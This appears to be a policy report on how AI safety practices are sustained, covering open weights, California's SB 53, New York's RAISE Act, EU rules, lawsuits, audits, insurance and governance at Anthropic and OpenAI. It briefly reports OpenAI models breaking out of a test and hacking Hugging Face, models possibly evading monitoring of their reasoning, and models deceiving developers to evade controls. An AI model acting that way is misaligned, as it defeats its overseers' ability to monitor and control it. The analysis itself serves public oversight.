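But the commercial value of keeping a model secret depends on how it compares with its rivals, not on how dangerous it is. If every developer's models improve, the fifth-best model may become capable enough to be dangerous but remain hard to sell. Its developer then has a commercial reason to give it away. Meta, which has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has more to gain from openness than they do.

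### The public benefits of open weights

Closed weights aren't always safer for the public. With an open model, independent researchers can look for hidden flaws without asking the developer's permission. A hospital can adapt the model to its needs and run it without sending patient records to an AI company. AI Frontiers reports that by August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Zuckerberg says that powerful AI will serve people badly if a few companies or governments control it.

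Özcan and colleagues, however, emphasise that nobody can recall open weights once they are released. People can remove a model's safeguards cheaply, and users can weaken them by accident when adapting the model. Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That became much harder to believe in 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The case for open models is stronger when their abilities are well understood and defenders have had time to prepare. AI Frontiers would permit open release by default but accepts that governments could require outside testing first. Özcan and colleagues would allow it only if there is credible evidence that developers can manage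 the risks. Either rule would catch some dangerous models that a developer deciding on purely commercial grounds would release.

### How long do these by-products last?

The public benefits of open weights can survive a complete change of company policy. If Meta never released another open model, people could still use and study Llama. The harms from open weights persist in the same way.

Developers will probably stay secretive about their most capable models for as long as they earn their money by selling access to them. But secrecy about any one model protects the public for a much shorter time, because open models catch up. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task.

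Readable reasoning is less secure, although it began as a way to improve performance. Developers want to keep performance high, but they also spend billions of dollars looking for better ways to achieve it. Written reasoning may remain necessary for the hardest problems for some time, and OpenAI thinks the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. But as models improve, more tasks will fall into that category. A developer that wants to keep the reasoning readable may then have to choose a less efficient architecture or pay for extra training, and make that choice again with each new model.

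## Can law make a voluntary practice last?

Readable reasoning, like most safety practices, lasts only while developers choose to maintain it. Legislators can take away some of that choice. California, New York and the European Union have all done so in roughly the same way, by requiring the safety frameworks that leading developers were already writing and making each company follow its own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the more ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

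### From promise to duty

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

A large developer must publish a framework on ten subjects, including how it identifies dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. It must follow that framework, so it breaks the law if it skips a test it promised there. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, which it can do in a system card. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. If it materially changes the framework,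 it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities.

New York's RAISE Act is closely modelled on SB 53. The governor signed it in December 2025 and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, signed the final amendments in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects, whereas California requires only a description of their approach. New York also created an office that can write further reporting rules, and developers pay its costs. Large developers must file a disclosure statement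 with that office to operate a frontier model in the state.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but a company that refuses to sign must satisfy the European Commission some other way. Zhu explains that signatories must reassess their frameworks at least once a year and send every update to the Commission's AI Office, with a changelog of how and why the text changed.

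| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 calculations | Same | More than 10^25, as a presumption |
| Revenue threshold for main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline after changing a framework | 30 days, with a justification | 30 days, with a justification | 5 business days, with a changelog |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
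| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. Even a developer that barely meets the revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than a day. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, or $1 million every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine at that revenue would be $600 million. New York's original bill had allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut both by 90%.

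A law with only a small fine can still help sustain a practice if it helps outsiders detect when a developer stops. In the earlier reputation example, a developer kept up an expensive practice only if there was a good enough chance that outsiders would notice if it stopped. Compulsory reports and whistleblower protections raise that chance, and they may do more to preserve testing than the threat of a $1 million fine.

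SB 53 requires developers to report only some safety incidents. A developer must report stolen model weights or loss of control of a model only if the incident leads to death or injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The last type of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, the reported damage was far below those levels. Whether OpenAI would have had to report the incident under the law would probably depend on whether the models had deceived the company and whether the test was designed to provoke such deception.

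### Could Washington override the states?

IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House executive order meant to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace them.

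A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so overriding these laws would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. In November 2026 both states were still preparing to enforce them. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York had opened registration for developers and announced a dedicated enforcement team. But the state's capacity was new, and Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the oversight office had made its first full-time hire only in September.

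Congress could override SB 53 with a federal law. If it did so without setting its own standard, the practices would become voluntary again in the United States, and companies might by then have less reason to continue them. A federal law that copied the state requirements would make the practices more secure, because developers could no longer hope to escape them by challenging one state's law.

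### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The company described its Responsible Scaling Policy as one of the practices the bill would formalize, and said companies would be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks. But shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

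The Midas Project criticizes the compliance framework for being much less detailed than the company's voluntary policy. According to Gallagher, the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The company can therefore break its detailed policy without violating the legally binding framework, which leaves most decisions to its discretion. Gallagher fears that if the company with the strongest reputation for safety responds to the law by promising as little as possible, other developers will do the same.

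Anthropic explained in December 2025 that its voluntary policy would reflect what it believes best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements", while its compliance framework would be used to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. A company may be more willing to try an ambitious rule if it can correct a mistake without risking a lawsuit. That is a reasonable case for having a voluntary policy as well as a legal one, but it doesn't explain why the legal one should contain so little.

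The split also matters less than it seems in the most prominent case. In February 2026, with SB 53 already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been its legal framework, the company could have dropped the promise as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification and doesn't require an official to approve the change. Anthropic had said that SB 53 would ensure that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly", which is a fair description, because the law still lets them do so publicly.

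The separate framework makes a bigger difference when a company breaks a promise without rewriting it. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint from the Midas Project that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and did not do so for its Astra models. Before 2026, this would at most have embarrassed OpenAI. California can now seek a penalty if the group is right and the promise is in OpenAI's legal framework.

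SB 53 gives some protection even to promises outside the legal framework, because it bans developers from making any misleading statement about how they manage catastrophic risk. Anthropic can abandon a voluntary safeguard, but it may not knowingly tell the public that the safeguard is still in place.

The compliance framework has also changed quickly, with Zhu recording four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. In March, Anthropic revised the risk levels in all four of its categories and added early ones for harmful manipulation, a risk named in the EU Code. In July, it revised the threshold for automated AI research to match a change in its voluntary policy. So regulation may have broadened what the document covers, but the company can still change a legal threshold by first changing a voluntary one. Anthropic lists these revisions with brief explanations, but it has removed the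 three earlier versions from its website, so outsiders cannot check the list against the texts.

### Do companies promise less when promises are binding?

A law that punishes developers for breaking their own rules but sets no minimum rules gives them a reason to write fewer. Suppose a new rule would earn a developer $200,000 in goodwill, but the developer sees a 30% chance that it will break the rule and be fined $1 million. The expected fine is $300,000, more than the rule would earn, so the developer leaves it out. If a regulator required the rule, leaving it out would no longer save the developer money.

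A legal minimum can lead a company to weaken a promise that exceeds it. In its framework, Microsoft halved the minimum frequency of its discussions of improvements, saying the change was "to align with regulatory obligations". California and the EU both require a review at least once a year, but neither prevents a company from doing one more often.

The EU's influence is also visible in xAI's framework. xAI replaced its numerical limit on lying with general criteria that are harder to enforce and that refer to "systemic risk", a term used in European regulation.

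Zhu's figures do not show a general retreat after SB 53 took effect. Among changes to existing commitments, the share that weakened, removed or moved them was 78% in revisions before 2026 and 72% in later ones. The share of changes that companies did not clearly identify rose from 60% to 67%. These comparisons cover only a few revisions by different companies, so neither difference means much, but they provide no evidence that the duty to justify changes made companies more open about them.

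Some promises may even have become easier to enforce. Zhu found that Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into a compliance document in version 3.0 of its policy and didn't mention this in the announcement. The move made the commitments harder to find, but California can now enforce them if the document is part of the company's legal framework. The laws also apply to companies with little interest in publishing a framework, and New York's requirement for detail will soon test how little a framework can contain. The most likely result is that the least careful developers will promise more than before and the most careful will put less of what they do into legally binding text.

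### The case for flexible law

Gallagher reports that the AI policy writer Dean Ball considers SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules a strength. Ball argues that the technology changes too fast for legislators to know the best safety standards, so technical experts should lead. Anthropic made a similar case when it called for federal requirements that are "flexible" and "lightweight".

The short history of safety frameworks supports part of this. A law that copied Anthropic's 2023 policy would have fixed in place a trigger for testing that Anthropic gave up less than three years later, and it would not have covered monitoring a model's reasoning. Outdated rules also make safety staff spend time on tests that no longer reveal anything.

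SB 53 contains one rigid technical rule, the threshold of 10^26 calculations. If developers learn to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power, the law will not cover it. The legislature anticipated this and told a state agency to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Any change would still need to pass the legislature. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that such choices about how to carry out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond California.

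A regulator can limit how much risk a company imposes on others and still let the company choose its methods. It could require a developer to show that amateurs cannot use its model to make a biological weapon, and let the developer choose the tests and filters. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write technical standards, but objects to letting the companies that must comply write them. In May 2026 a bill in the New York State Senate (2026) proposed a middle course, in which the state's AI office would set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, after consulting developers and academics, and review them every year.

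This would reduce the incentive to promise less, because a framework could no longer omit anything the standards required. It would also depend on a small new office judging what counts as an "unreasonable" level of catastrophic risk, a question on which experts disagree widely. And as the models of weak regulation showed, a minimum that is too low can lead some companies to do less than before.

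### Older laws against deception and carelessness

AI developers can get into legal trouble without violating an AI law, because American consumer-protection law prohibits deceptive business practices. A company does not have to say how long it tests its models, but if it advertises a month of testing and does only a day, it may have deceived its customers.

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. These are investigations, and neither company has been found to have deceived anyone.

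Penalties under consumer-protection law can be much larger than those in SB 53. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier Federal Trade Commission order about users' privacy. But this law protects the public less from weak promises than from false ones, because a developer can avoid a charge of deception by saying little or by announcing that it has stopped a practice.

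California went further and sued OpenAI in mid-November 2026. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims. The state was already investigating the Hugging Face hack, and *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) shows that it demanded information from OpenAI in late September.

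A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or river. Unlike a deception claim, a nuisance claim doesn't depend on what a company has promised. If California wins on that claim, developers would have a reason to keep safeguards that their frameworks don't mention. The case had barely begun by December, and courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends to modern products.

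People who suffer harm can also sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. In deciding what care was reasonable, courts often look at what others in the industry do. If most developers test for a danger and one stops, a victim's lawyer can use the others' practice as evidence that the company was careless. A practice that began voluntarily can therefore gain some legal force, even over a company that no longer sees a commercial benefit in it.

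However, a court can find a company careless even if it followed industry custom. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. They had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and most tugboat operators did not supply them. A federal appeals court still held the tugboats' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI developers could therefore still be liable if they all abandoned a test, but a victim would find it harder to prove carelessness without a competitor that still ran the test.

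SB 53 leaves these older claims intact, and its preamble describes safety frameworks as an industry best practice, which a plaintiff might quote. New York's law does not let individuals sue over violations of the act itself. In either state, a victim would have to show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, which could be difficult if a criminal used the model or several companies had adapted it. A company's own policy can also become evidence against it, though some courts limit this because companies that set high standards would otherwise be worse off than those that set none. Lawyers who fear such evidence have another reason to prefer vague frameworks.

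### Auditors, lists of changes and private regulators

The people who enforce SB 53 cannot easily see whether a developer followed its framework. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors use confidential information to check companies' safety claims. The lowest of their four levels of assurance involves a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

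Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of developers' safety practices every year, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The audit requirement adds substantially to the shared approach of the three state laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

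A second New York bill from May 2026 gives more detail on how audits could work (New York State Senate, 2026). Each large developer would hire an outside verifier every year and give it access to unredacted documents. The verifier would report any breaches of the framework, passages too vague to check, and public statements that conflict with its findings. It would publish a summary within 60 days. Developers could not make payment depend on the result, and from 2029 they could hire only verifiers accredited by the state.

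The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, so a lenient verifier could win more business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave good ratings to risky mortgage securities while the issuers of those securities paid their fees. Accreditation helps only if the state is willing to withdraw it. A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest further by assigning verifiers itself.

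Gallagher has a more basic objection, which is that Anthropic designed its compliance framework to be easy to follow, so an auditor would probably find that the company had followed it. Audits are good at exposing gaps between promises and practice, so they are most useful when the promises are specific.

Zhu's proposed fix would take much less work. Developers would have to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. The current duty to justify changes allows a company to explain the general theme of a revision and omit the details. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its policy, its written summaries omitted two of the five material changes, but its marked-up copy showed all five. A marked-up copy meets most of Zhu's proposal with almost no extra work, though it doesn't tell readers which edits matter.

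This would give customers, journalists and employees a better chance of noticing a weakened promise in time to object, though it wouldn't prevent a company from weakening one. It would also show auditors what the company had promised the year before. An auditor who reads only the latest version accepts every earlier weakening as the starting point. The EU's AI Office already receives each version from the companies that signed the Code, so it could compare them without any new law.

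Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a larger change called regulatory markets. The government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a certain kind of accident. It would license private regulators, and each developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better or cheaper ways to achieve those results, and the government could revoke the licence of any that failed.

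Gallagher compares this with American accounting, where an independent board overseen by a federal agency writes the rules, so companies do not set the standards for their own accounts. Under the plan, the public's protection would not depend on each developer's motives, and specialists would still make the technical decisions. The main difficulty is measuring how well each regulator works. A government can compare regulators by their clients' car crashes but not by the number of AI catastrophes they prevented, so a lax regulator might look successful for years. Competition would then reward low prices and easy approval. The plan would work better for frequent harms, such as fraud or data leaks, than for the rare disasters that safety frameworks mainly address.

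### Access before release

The federal government has also gained early access to new models, but on a much weaker legal basis. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, as an analysis in Lawfare explained that October. The order states that it is not intended to require a licence.

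The administration was already using stronger powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its most advanced models for almost three weeks has a strong private incentive to cooperate voluntarily.

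That incentive could help the public, because government specialists may find dangers that the developer missed. It is also stronger than anything in SB 53, since losing a month's sales of a leading model would cost far more than $1 million. But it depends on officials who can change their minds. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A future president could end the 2026 arrangement just as easily, and the current president could use it to favour some companies or stop enforcing it without telling anyone.

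State legislatures have to vote in public to repeal their laws, and courts can hear disputes about what those laws require. The public can check much less about the federal arrangement. In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose how its testing framework worked.

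## Can customers, insurers, investors and company structure sustain safety practices?

AI developers will still need customers, investors and staff if a new government repeals a law, and many will also want insurance. Any of these groups can penalize a careless developer if it has a reason to. Anthropic has also given a trust some power over the company, and OpenAI has done the same with a foundation, in case commercial pressure pulls either company away from its mission.

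### Customers mostly pay to protect themselves

In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. Developers also promise businesses not to train on their data, and hire auditors to certify their own information security. These offers are only indirect evidence of what buyers ask for, but companies seldom offer to pay customers' legal costs unless it helps sales. All of these measures protect the buyer, who would suffer directly from a lawsuit or a leak.

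Customers have less reason to pay for safeguards that mainly protect other people. Suppose a drug company sends a model 10,000 biology questions a month, and a filter against biological weapons wrongly blocks 0.5% of them. If each of those 50 questions wastes $20 of staff time, the filter costs the company $1,000 a month. The filter may prevent a terrible attack, but the company would receive almost none of that benefit. Given two equally good models at the same price, it would choose the one without the filter.

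Customers can also object to record-keeping that helps protect the public. Developers can search logs of how people use their models for signs of misuse, but many businesses want those logs deleted. Mowshowitz lists data-retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons the company struggled in the third quarter of 2026, along with several unpopular models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. This is one commentator's interpretation, and Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in three months.

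Customers and outsiders share an interest in safety when an accident would embarrass the customer, as in Tsoy's example of travel agencies with faulty chatbots. A shop doesn't want its assistant to help someone commit fraud under the shop's name. But this shared interest is weaker when a criminal can use the model directly, because no other business then has its name on the result. Competition may weaken it further. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asks whether American developers will rethink their guardrails when they face Chinese open models that are likely to answer anything.

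### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A large customer can also punish a developer for its restrictions. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted to keep its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

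In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work.

The case for the Pentagon's position is that elected governments should decide what the military may do within the law, and that a supplier that can change its model could interfere with operations. The case for Anthropic's position is that a company may refuse to sell for uses it considers dangerous, and that a government that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else. The supply-chain designation went further than buying elsewhere, because it also affected what other companies could buy.

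Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation made under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued integration into its systems as a national-security risk.

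On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the Pentagon did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

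The contract was small for Anthropic, which took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $200 million every 26 hours. Losing defence contractors and nervous commercial customers could cost it far more. Anthropic kept its restrictions anyway, which is some of the best evidence that a developer's convictions can outweigh a customer's demands. However, refusing may also have won it other customers and recruits, and a developer that depended on military contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

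### When insurance makes a company more careful

Insurance could supply some of the pressure for safety that customers don't. In the article on regulation by insurance, Trout expects insurers to improve safety most where a catastrophe would hurt outsiders, because customers already give companies a reason to prevent accidents that would hurt customers.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by charging riskier companies more, inspecting them, making them pay part of each loss, or refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards. They also sometimes fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

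Suppose a developer owns $10 billion and could cause an accident that costs other people $50 billion. A precaution would lower the chance of that accident by 0.1 percentage points, saving society an expected $50 million, and would cost the developer $30 million.

| Situation | What the developer saves by taking the precaution | Does it pay the $30 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $10 million, because it can't lose more than it owns | No |
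| Full insurance at a fixed price | Nothing | No |
| Full insurance at a price that reflects the risk | $50 million in lower premiums | Yes |

The developer in this example would be unlikely to buy full insurance by choice, because it would be paying to cover $50 billion of losses when bankruptcy already limits its own losses to $10 billion. Trout therefore concludes that governments would have to make insurance compulsory.

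Insurers don't always behave as assumed in the last row of the table. Trout cites critics who have documented cases in which insurers underpriced risk to win business, or encouraged clients to comply only superficially or hide information. Catastrophes are also hard to price because insurers have few past claims to learn from.

Trout proposes a narrow insurance requirement for catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. The requirement would encourage the creation of a specialised insurer for a few major developers, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents and have a reason to demand that they take care. The insurer would also have no competitors to undercut. Developers could not satisfy the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its owner, because the developer would still bear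 the risk. Trout works for an AI insurer, which did not fund the research.

The existing market offers little of this. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The reinsurer Munich Re and the start-up Armilla sell cover for narrower failures, such as a model that performs worse than its seller promised. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which would pay for less than 1% of the losses from the accident in the example.

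An insurer that covers only a model's ordinary errors has good reason to check the model's reliability, which customers already care about, but no reason to spend money checking for dangers its policy excludes. By contrast, the nuclear industry's insurers had a stake in preventing serious accidents, so they took the findings of the industry's inspectors into account.

### What shareholders can do to a safety policy

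Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Shareholders who want more profit can normally vote for different directors, but Anthropic's new shareholders have almost no chance of winning a vote.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the company's seven co-founders together own a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The public can buy only Class A shares, and Anthropic warned holders that they generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". Strategic partners including Amazon and Google own shares with no votes in most cases.

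Unequal voting rights have become common among technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. This structure protects founders' decisions, whether or not they are safe. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Meta's score in the *AI Safety Index* was about half of Anthropic's.

Shareholders without votes can still sell their shares. If the share price falls, raising money and paying staff in shares will become more expensive for Anthropic. A fall would also affect employees directly, since they could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

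Anthropic may also need to raise money from investors again. Mowshowitz estimates from the company's securities filing that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Its cash and the proceeds of the listing would cover just over a quarter of that commitment. The rest must come from future revenue or new funding, so a six-week delay in training would strain its finances much less than a year without a new product.

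Investors had their first chance to react to a safety decision on 30 November, when Anthropic announced the six-week delay to its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose roughly 7% at the opening. Investors evidently don't punish every act of restraint. But rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, and some buyers may have taken them as a sign of a more powerful product. We can't tell from a single price movement how much of the rise was a response to the delay and how much to the rumours.

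Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because the company must balance their interests against a public benefit. The record sale that followed shows that this duty did not deter investors, though they might have paid more without it.

In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did, and that it would lose to its rivals if its models could not help build their successors. Five weeks later, it unilaterally delayed its next model. The delay fits Mowshowitz's view that the filing played down the company's willingness to make sacrifices, at least in the short term. But shareholders who bought on the understanding that Anthropic's success depends on automating AI research will have grounds to complain if it limits that research for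 long.

Listing more clearly benefits the public by making a company more accountable for what it says. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Anthropic would have to answer more questions as a public company, to comply with securities law and to win investors' trust. Shareholders can also sue over false statements that inflate the share price, so a company that exaggerates its safety testing takes a larger legal risk once it is listed. Shareholders have less interest in a danger that would harm other people but not the company.

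Investors can also reshape a company before it goes public, as happened at OpenAI. Its early investors had accepted a cap on their profits, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit that controlled the company. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank made part of a planned investment of up to $40 billion conditional on a restructuring. It could press for this without a majority of votes because OpenAI wanted the money. That October OpenAI became a more conventional company whose investors hold ordinary shares without a profit cap.

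### Benefit corporations, a trust and a foundation

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, which must by law balance profit against other interests and name a public benefit in their charters. Anthropic's is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good.

Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

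The duty is hard to enforce. Delaware lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over how directors struck the balance, and courts will generally accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and acted within the bounds of sound judgement. Members of the public can't sue a developer for cutting its testing. The legal form therefore allows directors to put safety before profit but seldom compels them to. Public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller, and few of their decisions could endanger the public.

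Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust is supposed to elect a majority of the board, but that majority is narrow in Ortutay's account of the seven seats. The trust fills three seats by itself, and shareholders, which in practice means the founders, fill another three. The trust nominates the seventh director, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control.

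The trustees can't block a product launch directly. They would have to replace directors instead, and Gadinis points out that they may be unable to remove a majority. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders hold their special share through a company, and the share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 days. The trust's power has no expiry date. If the share lapsed, the trust would become stronger, but so would ordinary shareholders, who could elect three directors without the founders outvoting them.

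The trust's independence from profit does not guarantee that it will focus on catastrophic risks. In October 2026 its four members were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a national-security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

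OpenAI's non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has stronger formal powers. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, could have challenged the 2025 restructuring and used this leverage to negotiate conditions. The Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company. On safety and security questions, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

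| | Anthropic | OpenAI, under the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | The trust chooses three, the founders effectively choose three, and both must agree on one | The Foundation chooses all of them |
| How do directors weigh safety against profit? | They balance the two | On safety and security, they may consider only the mission |
| Can the trust or foundation stop a release? | Only by changing the board | Yes, through its safety committee |
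| Who can limit the trust or foundation? | The founders, especially together with employees | The attorneys general, who can also agree to change the terms |

OpenAI's arrangement looks stronger on paper, but the Foundation and the company share many directors. The terms required only two of the Foundation's directors to be off the company's board within a year. Directors who have approved a product as members of the company's board are unlikely to block it at the Foundation. The terms could also change. If OpenAI's structure lowered the price of a future listing, an observer quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to modify them.

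There seems to be no public case of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee blocking a product that managers wanted to release. The two bodies may have influenced decisions privately, since managers have a reason to avoid a confrontation. But the publicly known acts of restraint, including Anthropic's training delay, came from managers.

OpenAI's non-profit board used its greatest power once, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board did not need any investor's permission. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employee who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

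The board never said that the dispute involved a particular safety decision, so it was not simply a contest between safety and profit. But the episode shows that the right to replace a chief executive gives a board little power if the staff and the main investor can rebuild the company elsewhere. The employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

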